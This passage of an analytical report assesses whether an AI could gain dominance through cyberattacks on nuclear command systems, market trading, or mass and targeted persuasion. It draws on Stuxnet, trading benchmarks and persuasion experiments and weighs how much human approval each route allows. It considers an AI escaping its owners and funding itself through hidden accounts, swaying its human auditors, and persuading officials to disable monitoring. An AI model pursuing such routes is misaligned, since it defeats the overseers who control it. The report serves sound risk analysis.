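A decisive cyberattack would therefore have to disable nuclear forces or their command systems. Countries can disconnect these systems from outside networks, so the AI needs another way in and may then have to work without outside contact. Countries can also keep backups and send orders by several methods. The attacker would have to overcome all these defences in every nuclear-armed rival at nearly the same time. Otherwise the first attack would warn the others, and they could disconnect more systems or retaliate.

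Shared technology makes it easier to attack many rivals at once. Countries that use the same software share its flaws, and many use the same encryption methods. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency called recent discoveries by AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect key information. An AI that secretly broke a common form of encryption might let its owner read many governments' messages. That would be a large advantage, but the owner would still have to act on what it learned.

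Even then, the lead might be brief. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because AISI finds that such models trail the best ones by four to six months. The gap was six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. A state could extend its lead by keeping its best models secret, but it would need more than a few months to prepare attacks on every major power.

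### Stuxnet's limited damage

Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on physical equipment, succeeded in many ways without producing a lasting advantage. American and Israeli intelligence used this malicious software against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to *The Story of the Secret Cyber Attack on Iran's Nuclear Sites* (2025), it reached the plant's systems even though they weren't connected to the internet, and it operated for months before anyone discovered it.

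In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet could have made them fail. By February 2011 they were more confident, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported their view that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up some of Iran's limited supply of centrifuges. But Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges, so the attack had destroyed roughly 11% of them.

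The researchers also concluded that Stuxnet hadn't stopped or even delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, as the Iran Times pointed out. Albright and Walrond's *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (2011) found that average output had risen to about 150 kilograms a month, although the plant needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce it. Iran's total stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

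Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further and argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she reasoned that Iran became more careful about protecting its nuclear plants, while other countries believed the programme had suffered a serious setback and left it to progress quietly.

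Langner, a security specialist who analysed the software, concluded that its designers meant it to wear down the centrifuges gradually rather than destroy them all at once. The attackers might have broken more machines with a sudden attack, but Iran would have known immediately that something was wrong. The gradual attack could continue only while the damage looked like ordinary breakdowns.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded that cyberweapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He also thought that the complexity of building them makes attack harder and defence easier than people generally assume. AI weakens the point about complexity because it can supply a lot of skilled work cheaply. But a country with spare machines can still replace broken ones, which is another lesson of Stuxnet.

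Stuxnet did not use modern AI. Inside an isolated plant, it had to rely largely on instructions its makers had written in advance. That approach can work when attackers know exactly what equipment they will find. An AI that could adapt to unfamiliar equipment would be more useful against a target they knew less about, but they would be less able to predict what it would do there.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

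AI could make the defender's problem much worse by finding flaws faster than people can fix them. If researchers find λ flaws a week and each takes an average of L weeks to fix, about λL flaws will be unfixed at any time. For example, at 100 flaws a week and four weeks per fix, about 400 are unfixed. If AI tripled the rate of discovery and repairs took as long as before, there would be about 1,200. Defenders would have to cut the average repair time to about nine days to return to 400.

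Many organisations were already struggling in late 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the weaknesses exploited in the recent wave weren't new, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

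The gap helps an attacker who is ready to act more than one who is secretly stockpiling flaws. Rivals' AI systems can find the same flaws, and each repair may remove a way in that the attacker was saving. Defenders can also use AI to write and test repairs. The greatest danger may therefore come when AI has made flaws easy to find but people haven't yet repaired the systems that matter most.

Fixing the flaw also doesn't repair the damage. Gartzke (2013) argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberattacks usually cause temporary harm, so an attacker who wants a lasting gain has to exploit it with conventional force. A recent British attack, which the prime minister said AI had enabled, fits this pattern. Some Department for Work and Pensions services were still offline a week later, but regular benefit and pension payments continued.

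To dominate a country by cyberattack alone, an attacker would have to keep breaking systems as people repaired them. Let D be the fraction of systems out of action, a the rate at which the attacker breaks working ones, and r the rate at which people restore broken ones. Then dD/dt = a(1 − D) − rD, and D settles at a/(a + r). If people take an average of one week to restore a system, an attacker who wants to keep 90% of systems down has to break each restored system again after an average of about 19 hours.

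That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, but a real attack would be harder. Nobody responded to the attack on the range, while a country under constant attack would disconnect systems, change its software and go back to paper where it could. The attacker would need a very large number of agents working continuously, and people could approve only the general campaign. So an attempt to win by cyberattack alone needs much more autonomy than a single strike in support of an army.

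### What a state could still approve

The table gives the least independence the AI would need at each stage.

| Stage | Least independence | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Advises | Which systems to study and which flaws to keep |
| Getting into a network | Acts after approval of each main stage, and alone between them | Which organisations to enter and how far to go |
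| Working inside an isolated system | Acts alone, or follows a fixed programme | Whether to send it and what should make it stop |
| Starting the disruption | Advises | Which targets to hit and when |
| Keeping repaired systems down | Acts alone across many networks | The overall aim and when to end the campaign |

An AI needs little more than computers to carry out a cyberattack. At $168 a run, 1,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's would cost $168,000. Attacks on real networks would surely cost more, and an attack on industrial machinery may also require detailed knowledge of the equipment or a copy to practise on. The AI could also steal money to pay for other routes. Cyberattack is therefore one of the easiest routes for an AI to begin without permission.

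Even if the AI ran at one site, it might have to work inside thousands of machines belonging to other people. Its deployment would then cover many targets, even if only a small group knew about the operation. If those targets included automated military forces, that group might take control of an army.

A state could still have people approve the targets and timing, because most of the preparation happens before anyone needs to act quickly. Its agents could enter networks over several months, with officers approving each entry, and then wait. The spying campaign worked partly this way, since the group apparently handed its continuing access to other teams. A head of state could then set a single date for the attack, much as with a missile launch, and leave the details to the AI.

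For those decisions to matter, the state would have to enforce the list of targets with controls outside the AI, such as monitors that block connections to anything else. An instruction in the prompt might not be enough, given what happened in the 2026 tests. Outside controls stop working when the AI enters an isolated system, so a cautious government might send only a fixed programme there, or nothing.

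Waiting for approval is also risky for the attacker. An ordinary software update could cut off the attacker's access overnight, and a defender who discovered an intruder in its nuclear command system might assume that war was about to begin. Leaders who had months to prepare could therefore have only a few hours to choose between attacking and losing much of what they had prepared.

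## Could an AI gain dominance through financial markets?

Trading could make an AI's owner very rich, but it probably wouldn't be enough to dominate the world. Returns shrink as trades get larger, and governments can freeze assets or close a market. The AI would have to act autonomously only if its profits depended on speed, or if it was hiding from its owner.

Bostrom briefly mentions in *Superintelligence* that an AI might gain power by subtly manipulating financial markets, without inventing a new weapon, though he thought this might be slow. An AI could also earn money by predicting prices better than other traders, or disrupt the financial system so badly that rivals struggled to function.

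### Large trades reduce their own profits

An AI that expects a share to rise has to buy it from someone, and its own buying pushes up the price. This effect, called market impact, follows a surprisingly regular pattern, the square-root law:

cost per unit traded ≈ σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the amount traded, V is the usual daily volume, and σ is the daily volatility, or the typical size of a day's price movement. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) attributes the pattern to a shortage of people willing to trade near the current price, so that even a small order moves the price.

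Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law on every frequently traded stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, using almost eight years of records that let them follow individual traders. A square-root law has an exponent of 0.5, and the average across their 2,299 measurements was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small bias in their method. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls the law one of the most robust regularities found in 30 years.

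Suppose an AI correctly expects a share to rise by 0.5% more than other traders expect, and the share's daily volatility is 2%. If the AI buys a fraction f of the day's volume, its return after price impact is 0.5% − 2% × √f. Its total profit is proportional to f × (0.5% − 2% × √f), which is highest when √f is 1/6, or about 2.8% of the day's volume. At that size, price impact costs it 0.33%, two thirds of the 0.5% it would otherwise have gained.

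If people trade $1 billion of the share each day, the AI would buy about $28 million and earn about $46,000. Buying more would reduce its profit, and buying more than 6.25% of the volume would lose money. Sato and Kanazawa found that real price movements averaged about 0.84 times the formula's prediction, which would raise the most profitable trade to about 4% of volume. The AI would still lose two thirds of its edge, whatever the size of the edge or the volatility.

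Better predictions help a great deal because the maximum profit grows with the cube of the edge. The table assumes the same share, 2% volatility and $1 billion of daily trading.

| Edge before impact | Most profitable trade, as a share of daily volume | Profit after impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.7% | $5,800 |
| 0.5% | 2.8% | $46,000 |
| 1% | 11% | $370,000 |
| 2% | 44% | $3 million |

The last row is doubtful, because the AI would account for nearly half of all trading and other traders would notice that they kept losing. But the other rows show roughly how much an AI might make. In a market where $1 trillion changed hands every day, an AI with a 0.5% edge on everything would make about $12 billion a year, and one with a 1% edge would make about $93 billion. Either sum would be extraordinary for a company, but far less than the United States spends on defence.

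### How much is there to win?

Another rough guide is what investors spend trying to beat the market. French (2008), in *Presidential Address*, calculated that from 1980 to 2006, investors in American stocks paid more in fees, expenses and trading costs than they would have if everyone had held the whole market. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value per year. CBS News' *The Costs of Active Management* puts this at about $80 billion a year.

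Investors as a group can't beat the market, because together they own it. One trader's extra return is another's loss, and the costs of trading make active investing a negative-sum game, French told Tuck, Dartmouth's business school. If people keep spending $80 billion a year, by French's figure, on trying to beat the market, the winners' gains are probably of a similar order. A much better predictor could win more than that for a while, but the investors losing to it could move their money to index funds, which hold the whole market and rarely trade. French's figure also leaves out bonds, currencies and foreign stocks, so the worldwide total must be larger.

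Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund may be the closest real case to a superhuman trader. It returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to $100 trillion in less than 23 years if all profits were reinvested.

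Nothing like this happened, because the firm kept the fund small. Its founder, Jim Simons, believed that the trading algorithms would stop working if the fund grew too large (Fortune, 2024). He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and paid out the profits every year. His fortune reached an estimated $31.8 billion, making him the 49th-richest person in the world.

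### How well AI models trade today

General-purpose AI models have mostly lost money when trading on their own. In late 2025, the lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in the Alpha Arena contest. Four lost money (ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*). The best finished with $12,231 and the worst with $4,126. In the next season, an unreleased version of Grok won with an average gain of 12% (ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*).

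In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and the weather. Six leading models started with $10,000 each and lost between 16% and 31% on the Kalshi exchange in 57 days. On Polymarket, another exchange, they lost only about 1%, but over a shorter period. A model can forecast well and still lose money in these markets, because it profits only when the crowd is wrong. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes another benchmark in which leading models matched the market's forecasts but didn't break even.

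The largest test so far involved 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 16% of the accounts made a profit over the 21 days, although a 2.3% fee on every trade made profit difficult. The team later gave three leading models the same 416 trading situations, taken from a second group of agents, and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

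Good results can also be luck. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six mostly mid-sized models on replays of three periods of the American stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five leading models trade with simulated money for 30 days, and their rankings by return kept reversing.

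To separate skill from luck, Wang worked out how much of each return came from holding stocks while the market rose, or from favouring a type of stock that did well. Together, these explained 78% of the return in the median run, and none of the 91 runs had a statistically significant return beyond them. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, got a similar result with ten leading models and Chinese stocks. They hid the companies' names and the dates so the models couldn't rely on memory. Stock-picking roughly broke even for one model and lost money for the other nine.

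Hiding the dates from a model matters because its training data may describe the period it is trading. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022 without giving it any data, and it got the direction right 75% of the time. Strong results in simulated trading on old prices may therefore come partly from recall.

Professional funds have done better. Bridgewater, a large American hedge fund firm, runs a fund of more than $4.5 billion in which AI makes the investment decisions. The AI fund gained 16.4% in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Reuters' *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*. That was more than the 11.5% gain in the S&P 500 index of large American companies, but less than the 18.4% gain in Bridgewater's main fund. A few small funds that rely entirely on AI were also ahead of the market in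 October, though they held only about $30 million between them and were a few months old (CNA's *AI-powered stock funds bet bots can pick stocks faster and better*).

Many of these tests used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Greg Jensen, who leads Bridgewater's AI work, thinks AI is a few years from being much better than all of the firm's staff combined. Competition is the more lasting obstacle, because an AI gains an edge only by being ahead of other traders, who will also be using AI.

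### Moving prices on purpose

An AI could try to profit by changing prices instead of predicting them, but doing this by buying alone is expensive. The square-root law implies that raising the price of a share with 2% daily volatility by 10% would require buying 25 days' worth of normal trading volume, because (10/2)² is 25. The law may not hold for such a large purchase. Even if it does, the AI would have to sell the shares to collect its profit, and selling would push the price back down, so the manipulation would be profitable only if other people reacted to it.

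Widespread AI trading might make those reactions easier to produce. In Barton and colleagues' first test, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. In the second, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, and they chose the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't shown. Someone could therefore sway the agents' trades by influencing such a list. In *AI基金经理更厉害？*, an article about investment tests at JPMorgan, 李 reports that researchers have also warned that similar AI systems may choose similar investments and make markets easier to manipulate.

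Several AI traders might also raise their profits without being told to cooperate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which traders with private information used algorithms that learned by trial and error. Without communicating or making any agreement, the algorithms learned to make more money than they would have in normal competition.

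One way they did this was with a price-trigger strategy. Each trader holds back while prices stay within an expected range, and trades aggressively if a price movement suggests that another trader has stopped holding back. The threat of lower profits keeps them all cautious. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) argues that this behaviour isn't collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement.

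A person who approved each order would have trouble spotting this strategy, since every order could look like ordinary caution. But the strategy makes all the participating traders richer, including those who work for rivals, which is a drawback for someone seeking dominance.

### Trading too fast for approval

Machines already trade without anyone approving each order. On 1 August 2012, a trading system at Knight Capital, an American firm that continuously offered to buy and sell shares, went out of control and lost $440 million in less than an hour (凤凰网's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026)). If this took 45 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*, the firm lost an average of about $163,000 a second. At that rate, it would have lost almost $10 million even if a supervisor had noticed and stopped the system after one minute.

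People control fast trading mainly by setting limits in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the models traded every 15 to 45 minutes without human approval, but software outside the models stopped each one from putting more than 15% of its account into one market, borrowing money or transferring funds elsewhere. On the four-level scale, an AI like this acts alone on each trade, while people review its overall behaviour.

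Limits in the prompt are less dependable. Wang found that models followed a simple instruction to hold more cash in uncertain markets. But Barton and colleagues' agents took the same risks even when they had to state how far a price could move before the exchange closed their position by force. Automatic orders to sell after a fixed loss or gain would have improved the average result by about 0.39% per position.

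Slower strategies leave plenty of time for a person to approve each trade. Wang's models chose their trades once every five trading days, so a person could have spent an afternoon checking each list. Bridgewater uses AI both to advise human managers and to lead decisions while people keep control, according to finanzen.ch's *Schafft KI bessere Investment-Entscheidungen bei Aktien?* (2026). Jensen says both approaches have made money. An owner who wanted to approve every trade would have to give up strategies that depend on fractions of a second, but could keep most of the others.

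Speed also makes it possible to cause a crash. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points within minutes, though it recovered most of the loss the same day. An AI might be able to cause a similar crash deliberately, perhaps by triggering automatic selling at many firms at once. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions in 21 days when at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes of each other.

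A market crash would hurt a rival but wouldn't give the attacker control over it. Exchanges can stop trading, and central banks can lend to firms that run short of cash. The rival would still have its factories and army, and the attacker's own investments might lose value too. A financial attack could distract a government during a military one, and people could decide when to start the financial attack. As with a cyberattack, keeping the financial system broken would take much more AI autonomy than disrupting it once.

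### What the money could buy

In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* describes the theft as the biggest crypto heist in history. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* gives a higher total of $6.7 billion and reports that the theft took only about 20 minutes after months of preparation.

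Keeping the money was harder. Within weeks, the American government and private companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of it, or about 43%. Even the full $6.3 billion is less than 1% of annual American defence spending. Even at Pimpale's very optimistic prices, it would pay for only about a third of his proposed fleet of orbital interceptors.

American officials say North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons programme. It can do this because it is a state with weapons factories, engineers and an army. An AI or a private group with the same money would have to find people willing to sell it those things, and the most useful ones are rarely for sale. Someone who bought a missile manufacturer would still need a government's permission to operate it.

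Wealth also depends on other people respecting the owner's right to it. A share is a claim on a company that courts enforce, and a bank balance is a promise from a bank. A trader who threatened to dominate a country would rely on that country to protect the trader's property. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* worried that a trading AI might gather trillions of dollars and give its masters dangerous power. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant.

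That reply seems right about sudden, visible success. It is less convincing if the wealth grows slowly through thousands of companies and accounts that nobody connects. The owner could use the money to hire researchers, buy computers or gain political influence, and governments might not see a reason to act. But slow growth gives rivals time to build similar AI, which would reduce the trading profits.

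A government has the least to gain from this route, because it can already tax and borrow. A project that took the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project would cost around $300 billion today. A trader who won the whole $80 billion a year that French's work suggests would need almost four years to pay for it. Trading profits also come mostly from other investors, so they add much less to a country's strength than new factories would.

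Money matters more to an AI that has escaped its owners, because it begins with none. Such an AI would act autonomously even if it traded slowly, and it would need accounts under false names or a person willing to open them. Small trades would help it avoid attention and preserve its edge. In the earlier example, a trade of 0.1% of daily volume would lose only about an eighth of the 0.5% edge to price impact. An AI that started with $1 million and found one such trade every working day would make about $1.1 million a year. That would pay for about 6,500 attacks like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the Zero Energy range.

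## Would persuasion need millions of conversations or a few influential ones?

An AI could try to win over a whole population or only the few people who hold power. Winning over a population would take millions of conversations, far too many for anyone to approve one by one. An AI could influence powerful people through speeches, briefings and private advice, which people can read before using, but this depends on access and trust. AI can already persuade people better than expert humans can in text conversations, but most of the effect fades within months, and swaying one country's voters would fall far short of world domination.

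### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a conversation. Unless otherwise stated, a "point" below means a point on a scale like this, not a percentage of votes.

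Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points in conversation and by 6.1 points with a 200-word message. Of the eight strategies they tried, filling the conversation with facts was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques that political campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

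The models' claims were also less accurate under the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first. Almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a side effect of producing so many claims.

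Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adding about 1.6 points. At that rate, it would take about 25 tenfold increases to get from the 10.6 points of the best models at the time to 50 points. A superintelligence might find better methods, but some theories of communication hold that there are hard limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. Training methods made more difference than size. Picking the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies made a small, publicly downloadable model about as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. That would make it hard for one country or company to keep persuasive AI to itself.

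Chatbots seem to shift views on policies more than on candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 people, who knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at two to three points, more than the average political advertisement achieves. Lin's team ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, and tested more than 5,800 people across the three countries, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. In Massachusetts, the shift on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs reached double digits.

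### Does it help to know the listener?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each debated another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties when it had those details, but it had no statistically significant advantage without them. The details didn't make human debaters more persuasive, and GPT-4's advantage wasn't significant on topics where people had strong opinions.

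Other teams found much less benefit. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews this work and describes the findings as conflicting. One possible explanation is that Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two at each stage. An AI with so little room can't present many facts, so choosing the right argument may matter more.

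None of these experiments gave an AI years of a person's private messages, or a long time to learn what that person feared and wanted. An AI trying to persuade a particular minister might have both, so we can infer little about that case from the small average effect of giving an AI a few demographic details.

### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and could win cash prizes. The AI models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

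The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters only when the researchers made it write replies of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under these limits.

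Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

### How long it lasts, and whether people act

Several of the teams contacted participants again later.

| Experiment | Effect right afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots backing American presidential candidates | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
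| GPT-4o on British political issues | About 9 points | 36–42% after one month |
| AI in the contest with expert humans | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of ten months |
| Human persuaders in the same contest | 7.3 points | No detectable effect |
| AI asking for donations to Save the Children | 21 pence more from a £1 bonus | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

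The effect seems to fall quickly and then level off. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left only about 0.01% (0.4^10). The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and topics. Even so, it is surprising that a 14-minute conversation still had any effect almost a year later.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight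 ways to get people to sign.

Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, while most of the changes of opinion came from people who didn't. An AI might therefore be more useful for mobilising a movement than for winning over its opponents. But signing a petition is a small step, and the experiments don't show that an AI could get people to take serious risks.

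### What happens outside the laboratory

The people in these experiments were paid to take part, but a propagandist has to find an audience. Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued that AI can produce more material and better translations but doesn't solve the problem of getting that material in front of people credibly (Michigan Public, 2024).

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 fit his description. In one, a Russian group ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced most of its original content, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The group made some fake material with AI, but this was a minority of the work. It mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to superiors, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and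 Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

OpenAI gave the Russian operation five out of six for impact, its highest rating for any campaign it has disrupted, because politicians had apparently responded in public. The Russians said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. This was a modest result for so much work, and the group's reports may exaggerate it, because its members asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

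The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets ran almost 100 of them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the operation also produced batches of political comments for social media, but that OpenAI found little evidence that these drew much engagement. The articles, which had the audiences of established outlets, appeared to reach more people than the fake accounts did.

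A campaign linked to China did no better on social media. It falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, and most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response. In another Russian operation, ChatGPT wrote posts promoting a website but not the site's articles, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

These cases are weak evidence about what a better persuader could do. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. The operators also used AI mainly for posts, articles and paperwork, whereas the experiments found the largest effects in long conversations.

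### An audience that is already there

Companies that run chatbots already have an audience. Around half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's developer could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to it.

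AI companions may be an even better channel. Someone who confides in the same AI every evening has repeated contact with it and perhaps some trust in it, both of which the experiments lacked. Nobody has established whether the effects of many conversations add up. If a monthly conversation added a lasting 1.9 points each time, it would move a person by about 23 points in a year, but the total would stay close to 1.9 if each conversation only renewed the effect of the last.

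A crude campaign of this kind would be hard to keep secret, because journalists and rival companies could ask the same chatbot the same questions from thousands of accounts and compare the answers. A slight bias that appeared only with certain users would be harder to find but would probably also take longer to work.

### Approving a conversation and approving a speech

If a government had its AI hold one conversation with each of 50 million people, with six replies per conversation, the AI would write 300 million replies. A person reading 240 words a minute would need more than a minute to read each 294-word reply. Checking them all would take about six million hours, or a month of full-time work for nearly 40,000 people. A government could hire that many people, but it could hardly keep the campaign secret.

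The delay might also make the AI less persuasive. The handicapped AI in the 2026 experiment lost its advantage when it had to wait before replying and write much less. The shorter replies probably mattered more than the wait, because the number of factual claims explained most of the differences between persuaders.

A more practical approach is for people to approve the goal, the audience and the general instructions, let the AI write each reply alone, and then read a random sample of the conversations. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. Nine people could read that many in about a week, but by then about 50,000 of the 50 million people would have had a conversation with the same problem. Good instructions wouldn't prevent every mistake either: Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the facts,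 and the chatbots still made false claims.

Human approval is much easier when the audience is small. A politician can read an AI's speech, cut the parts that seem wrong and deliver the rest, so the AI only advises. A person could also review the AI's direct conversations with officials, though getting the officials to talk to it would be harder. If the AI sent six replies a day to each of 40 officials, one person could read all 240 in about five hours before they went out.

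Requiring approval offers less protection if the AI is trying to persuade the person who approves its work. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong goals could sway its human auditors. The AI might end up like Sotala's corporate adviser, whom no manager dared to overrule. A second reviewer who never talks to the AI and sees only what it proposes would be harder to persuade.

### From opinions to power

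The lasting effect of a mass campaign is roughly the share of people it reaches, times the immediate effect on them, times the fraction of that effect that remains. If half the electorate talked to a chatbot that raised their support by 2.5 points, and a third of that effect lasted until election day, average support would rise by about 0.4 points. This might decide a very close election, but it wouldn't change the result of most others.

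The other side would also have chatbots. Vargiu and Nai note that real political environments contain many competing messages, and that people can ignore the ones they don't like. Since even small models can become persuasive with the right training, a lead in persuasion might not last long. If both sides reached the same voters with equally good AI, much of the effect could cancel out.

The winner of an election also gets only the powers of the office. Judges can block a popular policy, legislators can delay it, and civil servants may refuse to carry out an illegal order. To remove these limits, a persuader would have to keep public support long enough to change the law or replace the people involved. Most of the measured effects of persuasion would have faded by then, unless the AI kept talking to people.

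Foreign countries are a bigger obstacle. A government can block another country's chatbots, and a nuclear power could retaliate even if most of its citizens admired the attacker. To dominate such a country through public opinion, the persuader would need to reach its people despite their government and then turn their sympathy into control of its armed forces. It would have to do this in every country able to resist.

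Persuasion could still help make another capability decisive by creating the political will to use it. For example, an AI could do this without designing a weapon if it persuaded a president to accept the kind of death toll that deterred Eisenhower.

### Persuading the few

The strongest reason to take persuasion seriously is that some individuals control things an AI would otherwise have to build, buy or steal. One official might be able to release money, open a laboratory or switch off a monitoring system. Others command soldiers, whose support a coup would need. An AI that could reliably persuade such people wouldn't have to change public opinion, and it could use what they gave it to pursue any of the other routes.

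Nobody has shown that AI can do this. A lead of a few points over champion debaters falls far short of the "social manipulation" superpower Bostrom had in mind. Officials usually know their subject and have staff to consult, and in the 2026 experiment AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). The participants were also talking to strangers about questions on which they had little to lose, unlike a general deciding whether to disobey an order.

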